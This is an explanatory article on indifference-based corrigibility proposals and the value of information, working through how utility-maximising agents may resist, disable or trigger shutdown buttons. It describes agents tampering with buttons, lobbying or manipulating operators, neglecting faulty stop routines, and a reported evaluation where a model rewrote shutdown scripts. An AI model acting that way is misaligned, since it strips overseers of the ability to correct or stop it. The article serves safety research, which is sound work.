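# How indifference-based corrigibility methods weaken an agent's incentive to gather information

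## The shutdown button and the value of information

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it, including attempts to switch it off. Indifference methods, one family of proposals for building such agents, change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the first such method in 2010.

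An agent's objective determines both how it ranks actions and which facts are worth finding out before it acts. If a method removes the agent's stake in a shutdown, it may also remove the agent's incentive to learn whether a shutdown is coming, whether the stop routine works, and why the operator wants it to stop. How much incentive the agent loses depends on the method. Measuring that loss requires an unmodified agent for comparison, so this section starts with the ordinary case.

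### Why an agent would resist its off switch

The agents in this literature are expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose the function counts paperclips. The agent makes no more paperclips once it is off, so it will make a shutdown less likely if it can do so without giving up too many paperclips. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, explains that the agent only needs to foresee that being off means fewer paperclips, and doesn't need a drive to survive.

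Writing a stop function into the code is not enough, because an agent that can edit its own code and still aims to make paperclips has a reason to remove the function. Telling the agent that its goal is a mistake does not help either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the subject its standard form, points out that even after an agent learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still judges the proposed correction by its current goal, which makes the correction look bad.

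Some current models tamper with shutdown mechanisms in tests. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The evaluators caution that the model often showed awareness of being in a test.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theoretical argument covers fewer agents than its users suppose. An agent may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people prefer, can count against staying on. Staying on may therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set. This seems right, but it concerns only how common the troublesome objectives are. If an agent's objective does rate stopping below continuing, the incentive to avoid shutdown is hard to remove. Thorstad also restates a theorem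 that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, most of them familiar conditions on rational preference, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. The most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about results, and not about whether it meddled with the button on the way. Some replies to Thornley reject that assumption.

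### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduced the matter to three steps. The agent acts; the operator presses a button or does not; the agent, having seen which, acts again. The designers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at stating what they want from the agent, and it may well be wrong, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping safely. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into a single objective that meets five desiderata:

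1. If the operator presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. When the agent builds helpers or successors, it has an incentive to build only ones that also obey the button.
5. In every other respect, the agent pursues U_N.

The third desideratum is needed because an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button can still do something alarming enough to make the operator press it. An agent that stops too readily can therefore be dangerous, even though it may seem safe. Thorstad leaves this desideratum out of his version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

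The obvious combination is to have the agent maximise U_N if the operator does not press the shutdown button and U_S if the operator does. This fails because it can give the agent an incentive to tamper with the button. Suppose normal operation has utility 10, a clean shutdown has utility 0, and the operator will press with probability 0.2. The agent expects 8 if it leaves the button alone, but gets 9 for certain if it gives up 1 unit of utility to disable the button, so it disables it. If a clean shutdown instead has utility 15, the agent expects 11 from leaving the button alone and gets 14 from giving up 1 unit to press it, so it presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to cause the press if the reward is high enough. When tampering loses 1 unit, the agent does better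 to leave the button alone if a clean shutdown has utility between 5 and 11.25. This range narrows as the loss from tampering shrinks, and the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, however small the loss, only if both outcomes have the same utility, here 10.

A fixed shutdown reward of, say, 10 would not keep an agent indifferent to shutdown, because the amount it stands to lose changes. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, and one that has had a run of bad luck has less. Indifference methods therefore use a compensatory reward that changes with the agent's prospects, so that it expects the same value whether or not it is shut down. Soares and colleagues, who used the shutdown button as a toy model of correction in general, found that their version of the method fell short of the five desiderata and called the problem "wide-open".

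Soares and colleagues' fourth desideratum is in tension with their fifth, because keeping every helper obedient takes time and effort that the agent could have spent on U_N. They note that an agent that put this obedience above everything else might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down if asked. An agent that never checks is no better, because corrigibility as they define it includes a tendency to repair a broken safety measure, or at least to report the breakage, and an agent can do neither about a fault it has not found. The five desiderata cover what the agent does and builds, but none of them directly sets how much effort it should put into finding such faults.

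### What a piece of evidence is worth

Decision theory has an exact measure for this. Suppose an agent must choose an action $a$, and could first see a signal $s$: a test result, a forecast, a look inside a box. The value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

The first term is the expected utility of the best action given each signal, averaged over the signals by their probability. The second term is the expected utility of the best single action chosen without seeing the signal. The difference is the most utility the agent would give up to see the signal. If the agent gives up $c$ in every outcome, the first term falls by exactly $c$, so the signal is worth getting as long as $c$ is less than the difference.

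In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) credit the concept of value of information to the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who defined it in 1966, and use it to predict what a trained system will respond to. They compare the most utility an agent can attain with an observation to the most it can attain without it. Because utility is measured by the agent's own objective, information that an operator badly wants the agent to have may have no value to the agent.

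For an ordinary Bayesian agent, one that updates its probabilities on what it sees and then maximises expected utility, the value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, although Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in a manuscript of the 1920s. The proof is short. An agent choosing blind picks one action and gets that action's average over all the signals. An agent that sees the signal first could still take that same action every time, and would then get the same average. It also has the option of switching whenever some signal makes another action better. In symbols,

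$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s],$$

because the average of the maxima cannot be smaller than the maximum of the average.

The two sides of the same inequality are equal, and the evidence is worthless to the agent, if the action that was best beforehand is still best (or tied for best) after every signal that could arrive. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that this is the only case in which evidence has zero value. Even relevant evidence can be worthless in this sense. A traveller who will carry an umbrella whatever the forecast gains nothing from the forecast, even if it is perfectly accurate and rain matters a great deal to the traveller, because no forecast would change the choice.

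Good's result rests on assumptions, which Skyrms sets out. Gathering information must not change the thing being observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also expect to reason properly after it gets the information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases where the knowledge itself reduces the payoff, such as learning who the villain is before choosing whether to read a crime novel.

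For shutdown, the most important assumption is that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this among the theorem's conditions and notes that information can lower expected utility when the assumption fails. The proof above relies on it implicitly by giving the signals the same probabilities $P(s)$ whichever action the agent takes. An agent that can push the button, or talk the operator out of pushing it, violates the assumption when the signal is about the button.

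Whether an agent accepts free information can also depend on how it scores actions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. A second box visibly holds a thousand dollars. Suppose you may look inside the closed box for free before choosing. Skyrms observes that an agent which scores acts by what they are evidence for should decline to look. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. The agent declines because of how it computes expected utility, not because it dislikes anything about the contents.

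### Conditioning and intervening

That last example depends on the difference between two operations that people ordinarily describe with the same phrase, "suppose the button is down".

A barometer is the usual illustration, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses it in this way. Say that it rains on 30 percent of days, and on 80 percent of the days when the needle reads low. Someone who walks past and sees a low needle should put the chance of rain at 0.8. That is conditioning: updating on the needle's having come to read low in the usual way. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down should leave the chance of rain at 0.3, because a finger on the needle has nothing to do with the weather. That is intervening. The notation for it is do(), so that

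$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{low}) = 0.8, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{low})) = P(\text{rain}) = 0.3.$$

Everitt and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a constant, while leaving every other mechanism in the model unchanged. The variable still affects whatever depends on it, but its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes.

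Operators press shutdown buttons for reasons, so an agent that conditions on a press learns something about those reasons. If it conditions on no press, it learns that whatever would have alarmed the operator probably did not happen. An agent that instead computes with the interventions do(press) or do(no press) learns neither. Indifference methods differ in whether they build conditioning or intervention into the objective, and the choice affects what the agent will give up utility to obtain.

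### Three reports and their prices

The following example was invented for this article, with numbers small enough to check by hand. An agent runs a workshop. The agent's operator will press the shutdown button with probability 0.2, and the agent cannot change that probability. Before acting, the agent can buy a report that is always accurate. There are three possible reports, and each is considered as if it were the only one available. The agent pays for the report whether or not the operator presses the button.

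The forecast reveals whether the operator will press the shutdown button. It helps the agent choose between a long job, which is valuable if finished but harmful if a shutdown interrupts it, and a short job that is safe to interrupt. The stop test reveals whether the agent's stop routine is faulty, which has probability 0.3. A faulty routine does damage only if the operator presses the button, and the agent can repair it beforehand. The shelf report reveals which of two equally likely shelves holds a part the agent needs. The agent has time to search only one shelf, and finding the part is useful only if work continues. Both the fault and the part's location are independent of whether the operator presses the button.

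| Choice | U_N, operator does not press (0.8) | U_S, operator presses (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Long job | 10 | −20 |
| Short job | 6 | 0 |
| Leave the stop routine alone | 0 | −20 if faulty, 0 if sound |
| Repair the stop routine | −1 | −1 |
| Search the right shelf | 10 | 0 |
| Search the wrong shelf | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent weights each column by its true probability. Because it cannot influence the button, it has no incentive to tamper, and Good's condition holds.

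Without the forecast, the long job is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the short job is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the agent does the short job. With the forecast, it does the long job when no press is coming and the short job otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The forecast is therefore worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 to the agent.

Without the stop test, leaving the routine alone costs 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2 on average and a repair costs 1, so the agent repairs the routine, even though it is working in seven cases out of ten. With the test, the agent repairs the routine only when it knows the routine is faulty. Leaving a known fault in place would cost 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so the repair is worth making. The average cost falls to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the test is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

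Without the shelf report, the agent finds the part half the time, and finding it matters only if the operator does not press the button. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. With the report, the agent always goes to the right shelf, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the report is worth 4 to the agent.

The values of 3.2, 0.7 and 4 all depend on the probability of a press. Suppose the agent wrongly put that probability at 0.04. It would then do the long job without a forecast, and the forecast would be worth only 0.8 to it, for warning of the rare press. The stop test would be worth nothing, because the agent would not make the repair whatever the test showed. A known fault would lose it only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 in expectation, less than the repair would. The value of the shelf report would rise to 4.8, since the agent would be more confident of still being at work when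 the part became useful.

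## Paying the agent for being shut down

The ordinary agent's sensitivity to the probability of a button press does no harm in the workshop, where the agent cannot influence the button. An agent that could reach the button or the operator would use the same sensitivity to work out whether tampering was worthwhile. Armstrong proposed removing this sensitivity by compensating the agent, in utility, for whatever it loses in a shutdown. This compensation also changes all three prices.

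### Armstrong's construction

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that minded being blown up would first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that didn't mind would leave both alone, because each extra step is another chance for the plan to fail. Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* (2010) gives an example in which an attempted takeover fails 1 percent of the time if the AI ignores its observer, and 2 percent if it also tries to control the observer. An AI that rates an explosion as highly as a successful takeover will therefore ignore the observer, who can then blow it up.

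The construction needs a random event X between the detonator and the explosives. Armstrong suggests a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X is 1, which has probability $p$, and fail if X is 0. The designers can set $p$ very close to 1.

Now group the possible worlds by their history. Let $E$ be a set of worlds that are identical up to the measurement, and split it into $E_1$, where X = 1, and $E_0$, where X = 0. Write $u$ for the AI's original utility function, and $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ for its probability-weighted average over each part. The new utility function $v$ equals $u$ in $E_0$, and also in any world where the measurement never takes place. In $E_1$ it includes a correction:

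$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) \quad \text{for } \omega \in E_1.$$

Averaged over $E_1$, the first two terms cancel and leave $U(E_0)$. Before the measurement, an AI with this history therefore expects

$$p\,U(E_0) + (1-p)\,U(E_0) = U(E_0),$$

and $p$ has dropped out. This is the content of Armstrong's Theorem 2.3: before X, an agent that maximises $v$ makes the same decisions for every value of $p$.

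A report that bears only on $p$, such as an engineer's measurement of how often the detonator works, therefore has no value to the agent. The agent ranks its plans by $U(E_0)$, and nothing in the report can change those numbers, so the plan that is best before the agent reads the report is still best afterwards. The agent will give up nothing to get the report, however accurate it is and however much damage an explosion would do.

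The AI is blind only to how X comes out, so it can still care whether the person presses the detonator. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the AI would behave as if the explosives were going to fail, and that a failed detonation would leave an alarmed person who could telephone the power plant. The AI would therefore still have reason to avoid raising suspicion, and would benefit from learning how suspicious the person was. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might then make little difference to how things turned out.

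The correction has to be calculated separately for each history, because otherwise new information can destroy the indifference. Armstrong illustrates this with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. The utility is 0 if the AI is blown up without a backup and 2 otherwise. If the AI is equally likely to have a backup or not, a single correction would add 1 to the utility of every explosion, because explosions average 1 and survival averages 2. Once the AI learned that it had no backup, it would score an explosion at 1 and survival at 2, so it would want to survive. Separate corrections add 2 to an explosion without a backup and nothing to an explosion with one, so the AI is indifferent in both cases.

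Armstrong also warns that the correction can be undefined. The average $U(E_0)$ is a probability-weighted sum over the worlds in $E_0$, divided by the total probability of $E_0$. If the AI works out before the measurement that X = 0 is impossible, both the sum and the divisor are zero, and what the AI does next depends on how its programmers handled the error. This is one reason Armstrong wanted a quantum measurement, whose outcome the AI can't work out in advance. The other is that the outcome's probability stays constant. The design thus relies on the agent never getting a perfect forecast of X.

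### The 2015 version

Soares and colleagues dropped the random device and applied the idea to the operator's button directly. Write $a_1$ for the agent's first action in their three-step model. The agent's utility is U_N if there is no press. If there is one, it is U_S plus a compensatory reward that depends on the first action:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

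The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if the operator had not pressed the shutdown button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

To see what this agent maximises, write $N$ for the first term, $S$ for the second and $p$ for the probability of a press. All three may depend on $a_1$. With no press the agent expects $N$. With a press it expects $S$ from shutting down and receives $f = N - S$ on top, which again makes $N$. Its overall expectation is

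$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = (1-p)\,N + p\,(S + N - S) = N = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

Soares and colleagues derive three results from this. Once the operator has pressed the button, no later action can change $f$, so the agent does whatever U_S recommends and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before that, it prefers whichever first action has the higher $N$, and it will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). It therefore chooses its first action exactly as an agent would if it maximised U_N and believed the operator would not press the button (Theorem 5).

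### Losses the agent does not count

The agent's score no longer depends on $S$ or $p$. Suppose the agent can write control software for heavy machinery in two ways. The quick way gives 100 on U_N, but the machinery won't halt after a press, which gives −1,000 on U_S. The careful way gives 99 on U_N, and the machinery halts safely, which gives 0 on U_S. The compensatory reward is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 for the quick way and 99 for the careful way. If the operator presses the button, the agent ends up with −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 for the quick way or 0 + 99 = 99 for the careful way. It therefore writes the quick version, and would do so even if the machinery did a million units of damage.

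The machinery example comes from Soares and colleagues, with numbers added here, and their Theorem 6 states the general result. If one action is even slightly better on U_N, the agent chooses it, no matter how much worse it is on U_S. The agent therefore will not give up any U_N to keep its stop routine working or to make the subagents it builds obey the shutdown button.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a similar brittleness in a game where a human gives instructions to an AI whose reward function may contain an error. In one version, the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect after reaching a state where the human can order a shutdown. If avoiding that state would slightly reduce the AI's reward, the AI enters it and can be stopped. If avoiding it would slightly increase the reward, perhaps because the AI can put the button's hardware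 to another use, the AI avoids it, and in the worst case the human loses 50. Carey also considers making the shutdown reward exactly equal to what the AI would get by avoiding shutdown. This creates ties between actions, and the AI's objective doesn't determine which of them it takes. If the human broke the ties, the AI would defer to the human whenever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

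### Pricing the three reports

In the workshop, the agent with the 2015 correction looks only at the column for no press and gives it full weight.

| Report | Score without it | Score with it | Price to this agent | Price to the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Stop test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shelf report | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Without the forecast, the agent does the long job, because with no press it is worth 10 and the short job is worth 6. The forecast can't improve on that choice. The ordinary agent, which counts the damage from an interruption, would do the short job unless the forecast ruled out a press.

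The stop test is useless to this agent because the agent would never make the repair. A repair subtracts 1 from the no-press column and adds nothing to it. Even if someone gave the agent the test result and it showed a fault, the agent would leave the fault in place, so supplying the information would not solve the problem.

The shelf report is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to this agent, compared with 4 to the ordinary agent, because this agent plans as if it will certainly be at work when the part becomes useful. It overvalues task information by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a press. With a 20 percent chance, the factor is 1.25. With a 99 percent chance, it is 100, so the ordinary agent would value the shelf report at 0.05 and this one would still value it at 5.

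Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated similar behaviour in an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds until people press a button, and loses 2 for each one after that. It gets 1 for each electric car throughout. If the agent doesn't try to influence people, they press the button at the end of the sixth time step, which the agent can predict perfectly. It can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

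Holtman first tried the 2015 correction and ran into Armstrong's zero-divided-by-zero problem. Just before the button press, the agent is certain the press is coming, so the condition "given no press" has probability zero. Holtman had the simulator use a value of zero in these cases, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. No other constant would have restored the balance either.

Holtman's own correction avoids the problem by not conditioning on the absence of a press. When people press the button, the agent receives the value of continuing with its normal reward from that state, minus the value of switching to its shutdown reward. An agent with this correction stops lobbying, but it still plans as if no press will come. In one run, it spent the sixth step, just before the press, upgrading the petrol line instead of building cars, and never used the upgrade. The agent knew exactly when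 the press would come, but Holtman writes that this knowledge "will play no role whatsoever in the agent's investment strategy".

In another run, a physical process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, after the press. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one fewer car, but it didn't, and after step 10 it could build nothing useful. It already knew everything it could have learned from a stop test, and it still would not give up one car to keep its shutdown behaviour working.

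### Managing the news

The 2015 correction can also lead the agent to spend effort on information that no task needs. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that will watch a coin toss. Heads gives it 10 on U_N and tails gives it 0, so if it just watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent scores each option by the U_N it expects if the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Building the arm therefore scores 10, and the agent builds it, even though the coin is still as likely to land tails as before.

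Suppose the arm already exists but needs a sensor to read the coin. Without the sensor, the press can't depend on how the coin lands, and the agent expects 5. With the sensor it expects 10, so it would sacrifice up to 5 for the reading, the same as for the shelf report. An ordinary agent that got 0 from a shutdown would sacrifice nothing for the reading, since it couldn't use the answer. The agent would sacrifice more if the odds were worse. If the 10 came from a lottery with one chance in a thousand, it would expect 0.01 without the sensor and 10 with it, and would sacrifice up to 9.99.

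Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which makes an agent refuse a free look into the box in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Here, the agent also treats its acts as evidence, and as a result it gives up utility to get useless information.

The consequences get worse when the agent can't reach its own button. It may then commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that the operator presses the button in exactly those cases. Such an agent would gain nothing from learning how likely a press is, but it could gain a good deal from learning what makes the operator press. It also has a reason to interfere with an operator who tends to press after news that is good according to U_N, because those presses remove good outcomes from the cases the agent counts.

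Armstrong's original version avoids this problem. A commenter on the 2010 post proposed a similar scheme, buying a lottery ticket and arranging to be killed if it lost. Armstrong replied that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the measurement happens, the ticket has already lost, whether the explosives then go off or fail. Dying therefore earns the utility of having lost and survived, so the scheme gains nothing. Similarly, an arm wired to Armstrong's detonator would leave the coin toss worth 5, and the agent would pay nothing for the sensor. This holds only if the agent can't influence X itself.

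Holtman's simulations show the same contrast. The agent could build an arm and gamble one step's production on it. If it won, it made 20 cars, and if it lost, it made none and the button was then pressed. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled at every chance of winning that Holtman tried, the lowest of which was 30 percent. With Holtman's correction, it ignored the arm and never gambled when the chance of winning was below one half.

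Soares and colleagues note a different weakness in Armstrong's version, which still leads the agent to act as if it had incorrect beliefs and so to take bad gambles. For example, if the explosives go off 99 percent of the time, Armstrong's AI would accept a bet that adds 1 to its utility if they fail and subtracts 1,000 if they go off. It accepts because the bet raises $U(E_0)$ by 1 and the correction cancels the loss in $E_1$, although by its original utility function the bet loses about 990 on average.

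A better correction may not prevent this. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown while also choosing sanely between bets that leave the event's probability unchanged. This weak form seems necessary for any robust indifference.

### Intended and unintended blindness

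The designers intended the agent's choices not to depend on $p$, the probability of a press, so that it would have no reason to change that probability. Even when this works, the agent will start long jobs that a shutdown ruins, but the designers accepted that drawback.

The agent also ignores whether it can stop safely, which is unintended and not needed to make it ignore $p$. An agent that scored its plans as $0.8N + 0.2S$, with the weights fixed in advance, would ignore news about $p$ but still count the damage from a faulty stop routine. Like the ordinary agent, it would give up 0.7 in utility for the stop test. (Fixed weights alone would not stop it from managing the news, because $N$ is still conditional on the button not being pressed.) The compensatory reward removes $S$ from the agent's score because it makes the two cases equal by subtracting $S$ from one of them. Soares and colleagues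 trace this to the tension between their fourth and fifth desiderata, because an agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until the press can't also make sacrifices for what happens after it.

How serious this is depends on what the shutdown problem includes. Thorstad treats the repair and preservation of safety measures as part of corrigibility in the broad sense, but not as part of the shutdown problem. By that standard, an agent that spends no resources on the stop test hasn't failed, as long as it shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent the request. That standard seems too weak for an agent that maintains its own hardware and writes its own software. A stop routine that nobody has an incentive to check will eventually break, and the agent will then fail to shut down when the operator asks.

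One commenter on Arbital's article argued more broadly that corrigibility was supposed to follow from something like intellectual humility, and that indifference only treats the symptoms of lacking it. The compensatory reward supports this criticism because it gives the agent no reason to find out why its operator wants to stop it, whereas an agent that thought its objective might be wrong would have such a reason.

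Holtman restores the missing concern manually, by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward whenever the agent could no longer achieve a minimum level of shutdown reward. The simulated agent then gives up the one car and protects its electric production. A similar penalty in the workshop, set to apply when a shutdown would score below −10, would make an untested agent repair its stop routine, and the test would again be worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This matches the test's value to the ordinary agent only by coincidence, because the penalized agent would value the test at 0.7 even if a press were very unlikely. It would also place no value on detecting a fault that did 9 units of damage, because such a fault doesn't reach the threshold, so the designers have to decide in advance which failures matter.

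### Corrections that change over time

The three-step model has only one decision before the press. A real agent makes many, and the right compensation changes as its prospects change. Arbital reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both coauthored the 2015 paper, that this leaves designers with two bad options. The correction, $\theta$, is the best the agent could expect under U_N minus the best it could expect under U_S.

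One option is to recalculate $\theta$ as the agent goes along, without its current objective taking the later values into account. The agent is then dynamically inconsistent, because it disapproves in advance of what its later self will pursue and has a reason to prevent the change. Good's theorem also no longer applies, because it assumes that the agent expects to use new evidence well by its present standards. If evidence changes what the later self pursues, the agent may prefer not to see it. Armstrong made the same point in 2010 about agents whose utilities shift with each new piece of information. Such an agent may ignore some information, or attend to it selectively, "because this is the easiest way to accomplish its current goals".

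The other option is to build the future values of $\theta$ into the objective from the start. This makes the agent consistent, but $\theta$ contains $-U_S$, so anything that makes a shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. The agent therefore acts as if $U_N$ were its whole objective. If it can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to keep its shutdown function. As with the stop test, evidence about safe stopping has no value to it.

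Holtman found a stranger effect of the subtraction. His agent could build a device that would detect when its reward function was purely the shutdown reward, and would then sabotage electric car production. The agent in the real factory always has the combined reward function, so that condition holds only in the calculation of the amount to subtract. The device therefore raised the compensation without causing any real loss after the press, and the agent built it and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the compensation sooner. Holtman removed the incentive by redefining the correction so that no device could detect the difference.

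Sources disagree somewhat about whether Armstrong's own version has the fault that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein describe. The 2015 paper credits Armstrong with avoiding the neglect of shutdown behaviour, citing his *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which adapts the 2010 idea to agents whose utility functions change. Arbital's article counts the 2010 proposal as flawed. Arbital seems to be right about the 2010 definition, because the score it gives before the measurement is $U(E_0)$, which does not depend on how things go in $E_1$.

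Soares and colleagues thought that managing the news might be fixable, perhaps by having the agent reason counterfactually about the button instead of conditioning on it. They expected the agent's neglect of safe stopping to be harder to fix, because the method relies on compensating the agent for damage in the shutdown case to balance the two cases.

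## Treating the button as set from outside

Soares and colleagues' agent manages the news because it conditions on the button staying up, and its own actions can determine which outcomes meet that condition. Causal indifference replaces the conditioning with an intervention. The agent scores each plan twice, as if something outside the world had fixed the button up and then as if it had fixed the button down. It then adds the two scores using constant weights, an earlier idea that fails on its own.

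### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Arbital describes an agent that scores an action $a$ by

$$0.75\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a, \text{no press}] + 0.25\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a, \text{press}],$$

whatever the real chance of a press. Like any agent with fixed weights, it gains nothing by changing that chance and still counts the damage from a bad stop.

But the vertical bars still mean conditioning. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.99, and a hit is worth −100 under U_N and 0 under U_S. If the press is independent of the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 0.99 × (−100) = −74.25. If the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, there are no hits among the outcomes where the button is unpressed, so the score rises to 0 even though the asteroid is just as likely to hit. The agent would therefore give up as much as 74.25 in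 score for a telescope that let it predict the hit, even if it could use the prediction only to decide whether to press.

A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a post about a variant of Armstrong's method, gives a smaller example. An agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each number equally likely, and makes one object per unit. It should make paperclips if the button is up and staples if it is down, and its score weights the two cases equally. The agent scores highest by pressing the button exactly when it receives 10 units. It then averages 10 objects when the button is pressed and 5 when it isn't, for a score of 7.5, but its actual average is 5.5 objects whatever it does with the button. The only remedy the commenter knew of was to replace the conditioning with do().

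With do(), the asteroid hits with probability 0.99 whether the agent supposes the button up or down, so wiring the button to the asteroid leaves the score at −74.25. In a discussion of *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, one participant objected that causal counterfactuals allow such "infinite improbability drives". Another replied, apparently correctly, that only the evidential version, which conditions on the button, has this problem.

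### Weights that match the agent's behaviour

Constant weights raise the question of which constants to use. The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, that the weight on a press should equal the real chance of a press, given how the agent in fact behaves. Let $d$ be the agent's behaviour, as a probability distribution over actions, and $d'$ some alternative. Let $B$ be the button's state and $C$ the outcome. Then

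$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

The behaviour $d$ determines how often the button is pressed. The formula holds that frequency constant when scoring an alternative $d'$. A behaviour is stable if no alternative scores higher at the frequency that behaviour produces. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one stable behaviour exists, though it may involve randomising.

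Arbital explains why the rule needs do() here. If the agent conditions instead and expects few presses, it does best to press when the asteroid hits. That makes presses common. It then does best to press when the asteroid misses, which makes presses rare again, so the agent never settles on a plan.

In Olah and Taylor's example, the agent has four actions. It can shut down at once, press its button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. With the button up, utility is the number of paperclips. With it down, shutting down at once is worth 10, pressing and then shutting down is worth 5, and the other two actions are worth 0. If the frequency of presses is $p$, shutting down at once scores $10p$ and making ten paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the agent chooses between them with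 a fair coin toss. It doesn't destroy the button, because that would score only 4.5.

The agent gives this behaviour a score of 5, but its actual utility is always 0. Making ten paperclips causes the button to be pressed, which makes them worthless, while shutting down immediately leaves the button unpressed but produces no paperclips. The agent ignores how its behaviour affects the button, so it has no reason to tamper with the button but also misjudges the results of its actions.

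### The three-sided die

In 2016 Taylor turned the intervention into an ordinary utility function. Before the moment when the operator may press, a hidden die lands on one of three sides. With a tiny probability $\epsilon$ it lands on $a$, and a mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With probability $\epsilon$ it lands on $b$, and a mechanism pulls the button down. Otherwise it lands on ∅, and the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility is

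$$U = q\,[X = a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X = b]\,U_S,$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Nothing in the world influences the die, so learning that it landed on $a$ is no different from reaching in and fixing the button up. The expected utility of a plan is therefore

$$\epsilon\big(q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]\big).$$

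The factor $\epsilon$ shrinks every plan's score equally and can be dropped.

The die almost always lands on ∅, and then the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does. It still behaves usefully because it can't tell which side came up. If it sees the button up, its actions can affect its utility only in case $a$, so it pursues U_N. If it sees the button down, they can affect its utility only in case $b$, so it pursues U_S and shuts down. It doesn't push or guard the button, since doing so makes no difference in $a$ or $b$.

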